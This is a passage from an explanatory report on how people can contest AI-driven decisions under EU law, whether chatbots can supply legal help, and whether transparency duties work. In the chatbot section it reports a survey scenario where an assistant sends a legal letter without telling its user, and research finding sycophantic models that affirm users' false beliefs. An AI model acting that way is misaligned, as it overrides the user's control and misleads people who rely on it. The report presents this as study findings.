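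### Legal routes for acting on someone's behalf

A friend or adviser can usually send an access request for Nadia if she authorises it. EU law also gives organisations some ways to act on her behalf, which differ in how much she has to do herself.

| Route | Who can use it | What the affected person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 80(1) | A non-profit body active in data protection | Find the body and authorise it |
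| GDPR Article 80(2) | The same kind of body, if national law allows it | Nothing, but she gets no compensation this way |
| Representative action, opened to the AI Act by its Article 110 | Organisations that a member state has approved to act for consumers | Nothing for an order to stop a practice; often sign up for compensation |
| AI Act Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Nothing, though the body may need complaints to know where to look |
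| Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives and others with a legitimate interest | Usually agree to have a representative act in her own case |

**Article 80 of the GDPR** allows a person to authorise a non-profit body to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for her. It can also claim compensation for her if national law allows. Member states may go further and let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, and only some have done so. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case that German consumer organisations brought against Meta, that a body acting in this way needn't identify a particular person whose data the company misused. This matters for people who don't know that software judged them, and for workers who are afraid to put their name on a complaint. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* wants the option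 made compulsory for all member states. (The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung is a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats.)

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. An approved consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a company from breaking the Act, without having to find a customer who lost money. For compensation, each member state decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. Nadia counts as a consumer when she applies for a loan to replace her car, but a rejected job applicant probably doesn't, which would exclude many of the people the Act's hiring rules are meant to protect.

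The GDPR is on the same list, which helps borrowers because the AI Act's notice requirement for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, a representative action under the AI Act is more likely to target a company that hides the fact that its customers are talking to a chatbot.

**Article 77** lets equality bodies, ombudsmen and similar authorities see the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system in Annex III if they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to show whether the system broke the law on fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, which took the case about the Finnish-speaking man refused credit for building materials, would have found such powers useful. But Article 77 gives access only to documentation that exists, and most providers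 don't yet have to produce it.

**The Platform Work Directive** goes furthest in giving representatives a routine role in how a system is run. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers' representatives as well as to each worker, and involve the representatives when they evaluate how the systems affect people. Only a human may decide to close an account. Workers, or representatives acting for them, can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, which matters to people who work through the same app but never meet.

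A driver who has lost his account doesn't have to start by guessing what to ask for if his union already knows how the software works. But many platform workers don't have a union.

Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and the fourth seems to have been Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). France was still drafting its law. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law, so a driver in France can't yet rely on these rights against a platform in court.

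### Money, choice of cases and missing data

Organisations can only use these routes if somebody pays their staff. In Coventry, legal aid has fallen by 70% since a 2012 law cut it back. Charitable and corporate money has grown but hasn't made up the loss, and most of it pays for fixed-term projects. Investors sometimes pay for collective claims in return for a share of the winnings. That can work for 241,000 drivers who may each be owed thousands, but not for someone who wants one wrong income figure corrected.

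So organisations have to choose, and they have good reasons to choose cases that affect many people, involve a well-known company and could set a precedent. Nadia's case is weak on all three criteria. A clerk could fix her problem in ten minutes, which would leave little for a court to decide. An adviser who writes one letter would help her more than an association that brings landmark cases.

If the bank makes the same mistake with other people, however, her file becomes useful to them. Suppose its software reads only the first employer on each application, and this has wrongly affected 2% of the people it refused. Nadia can find out that her own second job is missing, but she'll probably think somebody made a slip. An association that collects 50 randomly chosen files from people the bank refused has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. With 200 files, it has a 98% chance and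 can expect to see about four. If four people each had two jobs and the second is missing from every file, the cause looks like a fault in the software.

To get 200 files, the association needs 200 people to request their data, wait a month and hand over details of their debts and pay. They won't be a random sample, since people who suspect a mistake are more likely to take part. So the files could reveal the fault but not how common it is. A regulator, by contrast, can demand the bank's records for everyone it refused.

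The right of access matters so much to organisations because drivers, patients and borrowers generally can't make the other side open its records before they sue, whereas American litigants often can. In most of Europe, an access request is the cheapest way to get evidence, and sometimes the only way.

### Proposed limits on access requests

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. (This is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026.) An organisation can already refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a fee for it. Under the proposal, it could also do so if someone uses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

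Supporters of the change are responding to real cases. In one that reached the Court of Justice, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later and demanded €1,000 when the optician refused. Employers also complain that dismissed staff ask for every email that mentions them to get a better settlement, since answering the request may cost more than paying the settlement. BDA (2026), the confederation of German employers, supports the proposal but wants the article itself to define an excessive request, which the proposal deals with only in a recital. A definition would help both sides, since a vague rule also leaves people unsure whether their own requests are excessive.

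But the drivers also wanted their data for a dispute. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of her records even though she wanted them for a claim against her dentist. Critics think the proposal would undo that ruling. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, gives the example of women in Slovakia who asked for their medical files to prove that hospital staff had sterilised them against their will. It also argues that a test of motive can't work, because an organisation can't know what a person intends. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the package would weaken core safeguards in the GDPR.

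Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions, examined how four workplace cases might have gone under the proposed rules. Workers or regulators had won all four, which included the Uber and Ola cases. The researchers concluded that companies would have had more grounds to refuse workers' requests for their own data, and that workers would have had to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer to see it.

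They also looked at a proposed change to Article 22. At present, a company may struggle to argue that it needs automated decisions to carry out a contract if a human could have made them equally well. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would no longer defeat the argument, so Uber would have found it easier to defend its automated fraud checks.

These predictions come from researchers on one side of the argument, and a court might well have sided with the drivers anyway. The drivers wanted to check whether Uber's data about them was accurate and lawfully used, which is a data protection purpose on any reading. The more likely effect is delay, because a company could refuse first and leave the worker to go to court, which most people wouldn't do. The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but it didn't carry out a full impact assessment,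 so it is hard to know how much of the saving would come from stopping abusive requests and how much from people giving up on reasonable ones.

The proposal isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data, but would leave the definition of personal data formally unchanged. Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council, so the wording on access requests could still change.

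A narrower rule could deal with the optician's problem without affecting the drivers, for example by letting organisations refuse people who created the relationship only to demand compensation. Nadia would be fairly safe even under the Commission's version, as long as she writes that she wants to check whether the bank's figures about her are correct. An association that asks 200 borrowers to send the same letter, and says on its website that it is preparing a lawsuit, would be at greater risk.

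## Can AI chatbots supply the legal help that people lack?

A consumer association may be closed the evening Nadia gets her refusal, and it may not want to spend an hour on a €6,000 loan. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is available immediately and costs little or nothing. She could paste in the bank's email, ask what it means and have a letter ready that night. Many people in Britain already do something like this, but researchers know much more about what they ask than about what happens afterwards.

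### What people ask chatbots

The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, carried out the first large study of the subject. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, they surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their chatbot conversations.

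They most often asked directly about their rights and options, for example on faulty goods, tenancy deposits or dismissal. Many wanted help improving a draft or writing a complaint from scratch. One person asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had left months earlier. Another wanted their lawyer's email put into "normal person language". Some asked whether their solicitor was doing a proper job, and many wanted reassurance.

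Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on AI alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were somewhat more likely than others to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced the solicitor for some of them or whether people who couldn't afford a solicitor tried everything else.

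The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, so they will have missed most people who rarely go online. The 77 also chose which conversations to share. The solicitor figures are far higher than those in the earlier survey in England and Wales, so the new study may mostly have picked up disputes that people already thought of as legal.

Chatbot users were more likely to be young, male and employed. Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. JUSTICE fears that chatbots could widen the gap between people who get legal help and people who don't. That seems right for older people, who tend to do badly on tests of legal knowledge. It is less clear for the youngest adults, who often do badly too. Some of the people most likely to use chatbots may therefore be those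 who most need the information.

### What a chatbot can do for Nadia

Suppose Nadia pastes the bank's unhelpful letter, which refers her to section 14.3 of its terms, into a chatbot. A good answer would tell her that she can have a person review the refusal, suggest that she ask which income figure the bank used, and draft a short request. She would then know that she has a right, and much of the work of using it would be done. The chatbot might also help her decide to act, since it takes most of the effort out of writing.

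The chatbot is less useful for noticing that something may be wrong, because it can't see the bank's file any more than she can. It could ask whether she has income from more than one employer, and that might be enough. But this would only work if it asked and she knew that the answer mattered.

A chatbot can do very little for someone who never learned that AI was used. A job applicant who keeps getting rejected might ask why, and the chatbot could tell her that some employers rank applications by computer, but not whether a particular employer did. Most people in her position wouldn't ask, because a rejection looks the same whether a person or a computer made it. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong refusals, only 5% of people learn about the AI. Even if a chatbot got all 50 of them through the remaining steps, 950 mistakes would still stand.

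An assistant that watches a person's email could partly get around this by noticing each refusal and preparing a request for the data behind it, whether or not the person suspected anything. In *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) tested how people would feel about such a tool. They did the research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They held workshops with 60 people, ran an online discussion with 40 and surveyed 1,000. All the participants had used legal services.

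In one scenario, an assistant notices that a delivery driver's rent increase looks illegal and sends his landlord a formal letter without telling him. The landlord backs down, but participants were still deeply uncomfortable. In the survey, 57% expected an assistant to warn the driver and show him a draft, and only 18% expected it to send the letter itself. So an assistant that drafted Nadia's request and waited for her approval would probably be acceptable. (A request to a bank that has already refused her is also less risky than a legal threat to a landlord.)

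In another scenario, a warehouse worker uses a free app to claim sick pay. Its advice is partly out of date and mixes in American and Australian law. He loses his claim, has to pay some of his employer's costs, and finds that the app has no complaints process. Of those surveyed, 87% expected even a free tool to keep up with at least the important changes in the law, and 89% expected some way to complain. When asked to choose, 57% preferred compulsory rules for AI legal advice and 24% preferred a voluntary quality mark. Compulsory rules for specialist legal apps might not cover general chatbots, which are what most people use now.

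### How accurate are the answers?

The best-known error rates for chatbots are out of date because companies have replaced most of the models tested. *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's 2026 evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a 2024 study in which Ryan and Hardie put questions from their free legal clinic to four chatbots. Only 13% of first answers were correct, and 21% applied the law of the wrong country, usually the United States. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a September 2025 test in which six AI tools answered 40 everyday questions and scored between 55% and 71%. The scores also covered clarity and usefulness, so they aren't shares of correct answers. One of the errors was Gemini's advice to withhold money from a bad builder, which could put the customer in breach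 of contract.

Newer tests mostly use lawyers' questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen leading models 413 questions on American law, along with tools to search the web and case law. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% fully correctly. The grading was strict, and an answer failed if it missed a single requirement or cited one source that failed verification. If each question had six independent requirements, a model that met each of them 87% of the time would get about 43% of answers fully right (0.87 to the sixth power). Nadia only needs to hear that she can ask for a review, and the test doesn't show how often a model would get something that simple wrong.

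Lawyers also ask better questions. Sargeant describes a study by Kuk and Harašta of 3,847 questions that people put to a Czech legal chatbot, 70.1% of which included no facts about the person's situation. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that tests with well-prepared questions therefore show the best a model can do, and that people without lawyers will get worse answers. When they added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to 100 exam questions, accuracy generally fell, but they tested only three small, older models. They also suggest, but do not show, that the gap between answers to well-prepared and poorly prepared questions will grow as models improve, though better models might learn to ask for the missing facts.

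The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, asked AI models more than 22,000 questions about public services, such as how to apply for a benefit. These were closer to the questions ordinary people ask. The institute compared the answers with the government's website and found examples of wrong advice. But a computer had generated the questions, and the models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

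Someone with little legal knowledge can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between how relevant answers seemed and whether they were correct. In an American study that Sargeant describes, 15 people used Google's Bard to respond to an invented eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although it made errors they didn't notice. Two said they would send the answer straight to the landlord. Seven would have used it as a starting point for their own research, which is safer.

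Even a chatbot that does well in tests may not help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. The models did well on medical tests, but people trying to diagnose themselves were better off with a web search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. Legal problems differ from medical ones, and today's chatbots are better than those in the trial, but the result is still a reason to test how well people do when they use chatbots, as well as testing the chatbots alone. Sargeant found no British study that measured how AI-assisted legal help affected the person who received it.

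Nobody seems to have tested chatbots on rights over AI decisions, which may be harder for them than the average legal topic. Sargeant cites Curran and colleagues, who found more invented content in chatbots' answers about London than about Los Angeles, and attributed this partly to the amount of legal text online about each place. There is little online about a French borrower's new right to human review, and many pages on the AI Act's right to an explanation leave out a bank's grounds for refusing. A chatbot that repeated those pages would lead Nadia to use her weaker argument with the bank.

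A specialised tool can avoid some of this. People's Law School, a legal education charity in British Columbia, runs a chatbot called Beagle+ that draws its answers from the charity's own up-to-date material. Sargeant reports that its accuracy was about 70% on 42 questions before launch and over 99% in 5,300 later conversations that lawyers reviewed. The second figure is impressive, though the two aren't comparable because the first set of questions was meant to be hard. Reviewing the conversations also took a lot of lawyers' time. Alaska's courts planned to use 91 questions to test their chatbot on dead people's estates, but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers took too much work.

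### Do friendly chatbots reinforce false beliefs?

Many of the people who talked to JUSTICE wanted comfort as well as information, and one wrote that they felt "lost and powerless". Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that combining the two can be risky. They trained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on general knowledge, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average, 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

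Models that the researchers trained in the same way to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so the cause was probably warmth rather than the extra training. The experiment used older models and no legal questions, but *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on legal consultations, found something similar. Models accepted the client's version of events without checking it and then produced legal arguments to support it.

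This could hurt Nadia in two ways. If she writes that banks aren't allowed to let a computer decide, a chatbot that agrees will draft a confident letter based on that false claim, which the bank can easily reject. If she writes that she obviously earns too little and nothing can be done, and the chatbot kindly agrees, she won't send a letter at all, and nobody will record that she didn't. The second seems more worrying to me because refused borrowers so easily blame themselves. She can reduce the risk by asking whether the bank could have made a mistake instead of stating what she believes. According to *SWAY* (2026), earlier experiments found that models agree with users much less when users ask questions.

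### More claims, and perhaps more weak ones

If chatbots help people to use their rights, courts and companies should see more claims. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), the press release for the study, notes that county court claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but JUSTICE points out that this doesn't show that chatbots caused the rise. The first figure was unusually low, and the courts were still recovering from the pandemic. Many county court claims also come from companies collecting debts, not from people like Nadia.

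Employment tribunals are a better place to look, because most of their claims come from workers. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that new claims by individuals rose by 28% in a year while the number the tribunals dealt with fell by 6%, so the backlog would have grown even without extra claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports judges' warnings that AI is adding to the volume and complexity of claims, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) says they call the evidence on complexity anecdotal. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that one in three of the British employers that have seen more disputes call AI-written complaints a significant cause, though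 employers have an obvious interest in this view. An employment lawyer could see the same trend as progress, and The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks AI has made Ireland's complaints process more accessible.

The known cases give a biased picture of how people use chatbots for legal help. Sargeant cites a count of at least 37 British cases, up to April 2026, in which people without lawyers had used AI to prepare documents. These came to light because the documents cited court rulings that don't exist, so the count would miss people who used a chatbot well.

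More claims can mean both that more people use their rights and that more weak claims arrive. Suppose a tribunal used to receive 1,000 claims a year, 500 of them good, and decided them all. Chatbots bring in another 280, of which 100 are good. More people with a good case now reach the tribunal, but if it can still decide only 1,000 claims a year and takes them in random order, it will decide about 469 good ones, fewer than before. The extra claimants have done nothing wrong, and the tribunal needs either more staff or a quick way to sort claims. Tribunals have so far responded more cheaply, with new guidance that stresses how hard it is to get a temporary order before the full hearing, as Dino (2026) reports in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*.

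A bank's review desk could face the same problem if every refused borrower sends a letter. It would be easier to solve there, since a reviewer can check one income figure against one payslip in a few minutes, but only if the reviewer can find the figure. A chatbot will readily write Nadia four pages on the GDPR that don't mention her second job until page three, so she should ask it for two sentences and attach the payslip.

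## Are transparency duties worth having if few individuals use them?

Most people in Nadia's position will probably never ask the bank for a review, even with a chatbot to write the letter. The duty to explain could still be worth having. A bank that may have to justify a refusal might build its scoring system more carefully, one borrower's complaint might uncover a mistake that affects thousands, and researchers might find faults in published records that borrowers don't read.

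### Do companies decide better when they have to explain?

Germany offers a rough test. The credit bureau SCHUFA, which wouldn't tell OQ how it weighed her data, holds data on about 68 million people, according to the German consumer federation vzbv's report *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve published criteria. The old method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes how consumers can now work out their own score from a public list of points. For example, having no payment problems on record earns 264 of the 999 possible points.

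SCHUFA changed its score even though few people seem to have pressed for the change by using their rights. Fiedler (2026) reports that many consumers had apparently never used the company's free postal service for checking their data.

It is less clear that the duty to explain caused the change. SCHUFA announced the new score in April 2025, after the EU Court of Justice had ruled twice on credit scoring. But according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, SCHUFA's chief executive began making its procedures more transparent about five years ago, before either ruling.

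The change also left much of the scoring hidden. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA still uses other models, some of them more complex. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) mentions a separate score for mortgages, and *Bericht* (ntv, 2026) calls these scores invisible. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the criticism. A company can evidently satisfy a duty to explain with a simple public score and keep selling complicated ones. A simple score also isn't necessarily more accurate. To find out whether decisions improved, someone would have to compare wrong refusals before and after March 2026.

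Workplace safety offers better evidence of deterrence. From 2009 the American safety agency OSHA sent local media a press release about any employer whose fine exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured the effect of this publicity by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff, where employers are much alike. After a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

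However, this improvement happened only where unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Johnson attributes this pattern to employers wanting to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

Refused borrowers have no union, and a notice that a bank uses AI is much milder than a press release saying that it broke the law. So a bank may have little to fear from Nadia, and probably has more to fear from a consumer association or newspaper that could use what she finds out.

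### The man who learned he was on a terrorist list

Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, describes how the American credit bureau TransUnion put an alert on people's reports if their name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It compared only first and last names, and more than 8,000 people ended up with a false alert. One of them, Ramirez, found out from a salesperson when he tried to buy a car. He became the lead plaintiff in a case that went to the US Supreme Court.

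One person's bad experience thus revealed a fault that affected thousands. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract similarly led to a ruling for the whole EU, although Langenbucher and Bauer ask whether that ruling makes credit scoring more transparent.

Even if very few people use their rights, they can expose a common fault. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 200 people. If one in 100 of them complains, the bank has an 87% chance of getting at least one complaint. If one in 1,000 complains, the chance is 18%. It is also 18% if one in 100 complains but the fault affects only 20 people, so complaints are a poor way to find rare faults.

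Somebody must also notice that the same mistake affects other people. A clerk who corrects Nadia's income and closes her file helps her but not the other 199.

Solove uses the Ramirez case to argue against relying on individuals. Many of the other people TransUnion had wrongly flagged did not know what their reports said, and the Supreme Court let people sue only if TransUnion had sent the false alert to someone else. An inspector who asked how TransUnion matched names would have quickly seen the problem.

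### What researchers learned from 116 bias audits

New York's law on hiring tools is a good test of whether published records help people other than job applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every bias audit that employers published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

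The six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They had audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

They did learn things that no applicant could have found out alone:

- In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios always involved race, or race and sex together, and never sex alone.
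- Reports that four employers had posted about tools from one company, HireVue, probably came from the same analysis. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.
- Some auditors used invented test data. One kind consisted of scores from a random number generator, which say nothing about how the tool treats real applicants.

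The audits of scoring tools also measured the wrong thing. They reported how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1 between the two groups' rates, even if the employer interviewed only the top ten scorers and nine of them were men.

Missing data hid even more, because auditors leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the ratios. 83% of the audits had some applicants like this, and several had more applicants with missing data than without.

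Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants haven't stated their sex, and the published ratio excludes them. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio including them would be 0.64. If the tool instead advanced all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.21.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of people with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, while still assuming the worst about how the tool treated them, the figure was 28%. These percentages show how little the audits can rule out, and are not estimates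 of how many tools discriminate.

Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but they published their data and code, so others can check the results. Their main finding is that the law is badly designed. They couldn't show that any particular employer had discriminated, and they knew of no enforcement action by the city.

That is still a benefit because legislators elsewhere can avoid the same mistakes, and it required nothing of job applicants. It would have taken much less time if employers had to send each audit to the city in a standard format and the city kept them all on one web page, as the paper recommends. The hundreds of hours could then have gone into checking the audits.

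### Reasons for people who do nothing with them

Perhaps a bank that refuses Nadia a loan also owes her a reason out of respect, just as a manager owes one to an employee she dismisses, even if neither Nadia nor the employee will ever dispute the decision. This argument for explanations doesn't depend on people using them, so a low use rate can't refute it.

But this argument supports only some transparency duties. If everyone is owed a reason, the bank should put it in the refusal email, because a right that people like Nadia must know about and invoke gives reasons only to those who ask. A government also can't use the argument to decide how much to spend on explanations when it could spend the money on preventing wrong refusals.

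German law has been moving both towards and away from transparency. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's old score, and taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026) reports that consumers should get information if the score puts a contract at risk. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), thinks this sets a dangerous course. One could argue in her support that people who are owed reasons for their score are owed them before they lose a flat because of it. Since 20 November, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026), SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most.

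### Why some scholars would rely less on individual rights

The legal scholars Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy". They compare explanations with online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy they haven't read and the company can say they agreed. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation of an algorithm. Explanations may be worse than consent, because even someone with all three may get one that is too poor to use. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale call the risk an "illusion of remedy" and ask whether people need a right to better decisions instead.

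They also argue that algorithms often harm groups, whereas data protection law gives rights to individuals. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names online. On one website, names associated with Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting that the person had an arrest record. Someone who saw one of these adverts would have had no way of knowing about this difference, and an explanation of that advert might not have revealed it.

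Solove's main objection is that there is too much data for one person to check. Hundreds or thousands of organisations hold data about each of us and keep changing it, so checking it all would be hard even for a large team working full time. He compares relying on privacy rights to giving one person a dagger to fight an army. Rights become "an endless burden of chores", and when people don't do the chores, commentators conclude they don't care about privacy.

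He saw an example in the San Francisco Chronicle, where California's privacy regulator advertised people's rights with the words "The ball is in your court". In TeachPrivacy's *Why Individual Rights Can't Protect Privacy*, he praises the effort to educate people but objects that the slogan makes them responsible for something they are ill-equipped to do and sets them up for blame.

The organisations have little reason to find mistakes themselves. A credit bureau loses almost nothing when it gets someone's score wrong, even though that person may be refused a loan. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission report, cited by Solove, found that about 5% of American consumers had an error in a credit report serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 320 mistakes daily.

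The argument from numbers is weaker for AI decisions than for privacy in general. Nadia has to deal with one refusal from one bank, rather than police a thousand databases, and she knows when the refusal happened. The argument about groups is harder to answer, because a rejected job applicant can't discover from her own file that a tool favours men, however well she knows the law.

If enforcement depends mainly on complaints, confident and well-informed people will get mistakes in their cases corrected, while those with the most to lose, like the needier Pennsylvanians who ignored the letters about food assistance, may benefit least.

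### Measures that need nobody to complain

Both critics would put more of the burden on organisations and regulators. The table compares five ways of doing this for a bank that refuses 10,000 loans a year. The hours are based on rough assumptions of ten minutes to review a file and an hour to check one against the applicant's payslips.

| Measure | Main cost | Would it find Nadia's missing income? | What it would miss |
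|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by a regulator | About 300 hours to check 300 random refusals | Only if her file is in the sample and the inspector asks for payslips | Rare faults, and banks that nobody inspects |
| Assessment before the system goes into use | Staff time and a later launch | Perhaps, if someone tests an applicant with two jobs | Faults that appear later, or that the bank prefers not to look for |
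| Public register | Little for each bank, but someone has to check the entries | No | Systems that nobody declares, and mistakes in single cases |
| Human review of every refusal | About 1,700 hours, or one full-time employee | Only if the reviewer asks for payslips | Patterns across files, and errors the reviewer also makes |
| Automatic correction | Little, once someone knows the fault | Yes, if the bank has found the fault in another case | Faults that nobody has found |

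**Inspection** has the best evidence behind it. After a typical OSHA inspection, later inspections of the same workplace found 48% fewer violations. But OSHA had only about 2,000 inspectors nationwide. Inspectors also need to know what to look for, and New York's department missed most of the problems the state's auditors found. Edwards and Veale point out that data protection authorities are often badly underfunded and short of technical experts.

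The GDPR already requires companies to assess many systems like the one that refused Nadia before using them. If the assessment shows a high risk, the company must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale think these assessments could work very well, but they also fear "more form-filling jobs and ticked boxes". They are more sceptical of voluntary certificates, because earlier privacy seals often failed to protect people.

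The value of a **public register** depends on what organisations enter in it. New York City keeps one for its own agencies' algorithms, separate from the hiring law. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the list is still incomplete three years after auditors first criticised the city, partly because agencies decide for themselves what to report. The city says this year's list has a record number of tools. A longer list helps journalists decide what to investigate, but a resident can't use it to find out whether a tool got her case wrong.

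Automatic human review would save Nadia from having to ask for it, and a bank of this size can probably afford one extra employee. The danger is automation bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" automated decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do better.

He also describes a British medical school that used a computer program to sort applications in the 1980s. The program had learned from the school's earlier decisions, in which staff had discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, so it did the same. If the same staff had reviewed the rejections, they would probably have agreed with most of them. Someone who compared admission rates across groups could have found the problem without reading any applications.

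**Automatic correction** means that a bank that finds a fault reruns every affected application and writes to the people concerned. Nadia would get her loan because another borrower complained, or because an inspector happened to pick a file that showed the fault. Some rules work even if nobody finds a mistake. American credit bureaus, for example, generally may not report a bankruptcy more than ten years old, whether or not the person knows about the rule.

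If a regulator could add only one of these, random inspection with payslips, followed by automatic correction, looks like the best use of time. It takes less than a fifth as many hours as reviewing every refusal. A sample of 300 files should also reveal a fairly common fault, such as software that ignores second jobs.

### Why inspectors still need people who know their rights

The strongest reply to the critics starts from Solove's own point that many violations come to regulators' attention through individual complaints. Complaints help a regulator with a few dozen staff and thousands of banks, employers and landlords to watch decide where to look first. Complaints also reveal problems the regulator hadn't thought of. For example, an inspector who has never heard of the second-job fault may check 300 files for racial bias without ever asking for a payslip.

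The OSHA results support this reply too. Publicity about unsafe workplaces did not depend on individual complaints, but it worked only where workers were organised well enough to use it. Enforcement by regulators may therefore work better when the people it protects know the rules.

Laws also need people to defend them. Colorado repealed its AI law before anyone could use it, and the EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. People who have never heard of a right won't object when a legislature weakens it or notice if a regulator stops enforcing it. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether public knowledge of AI rights affects what legislators do with them.

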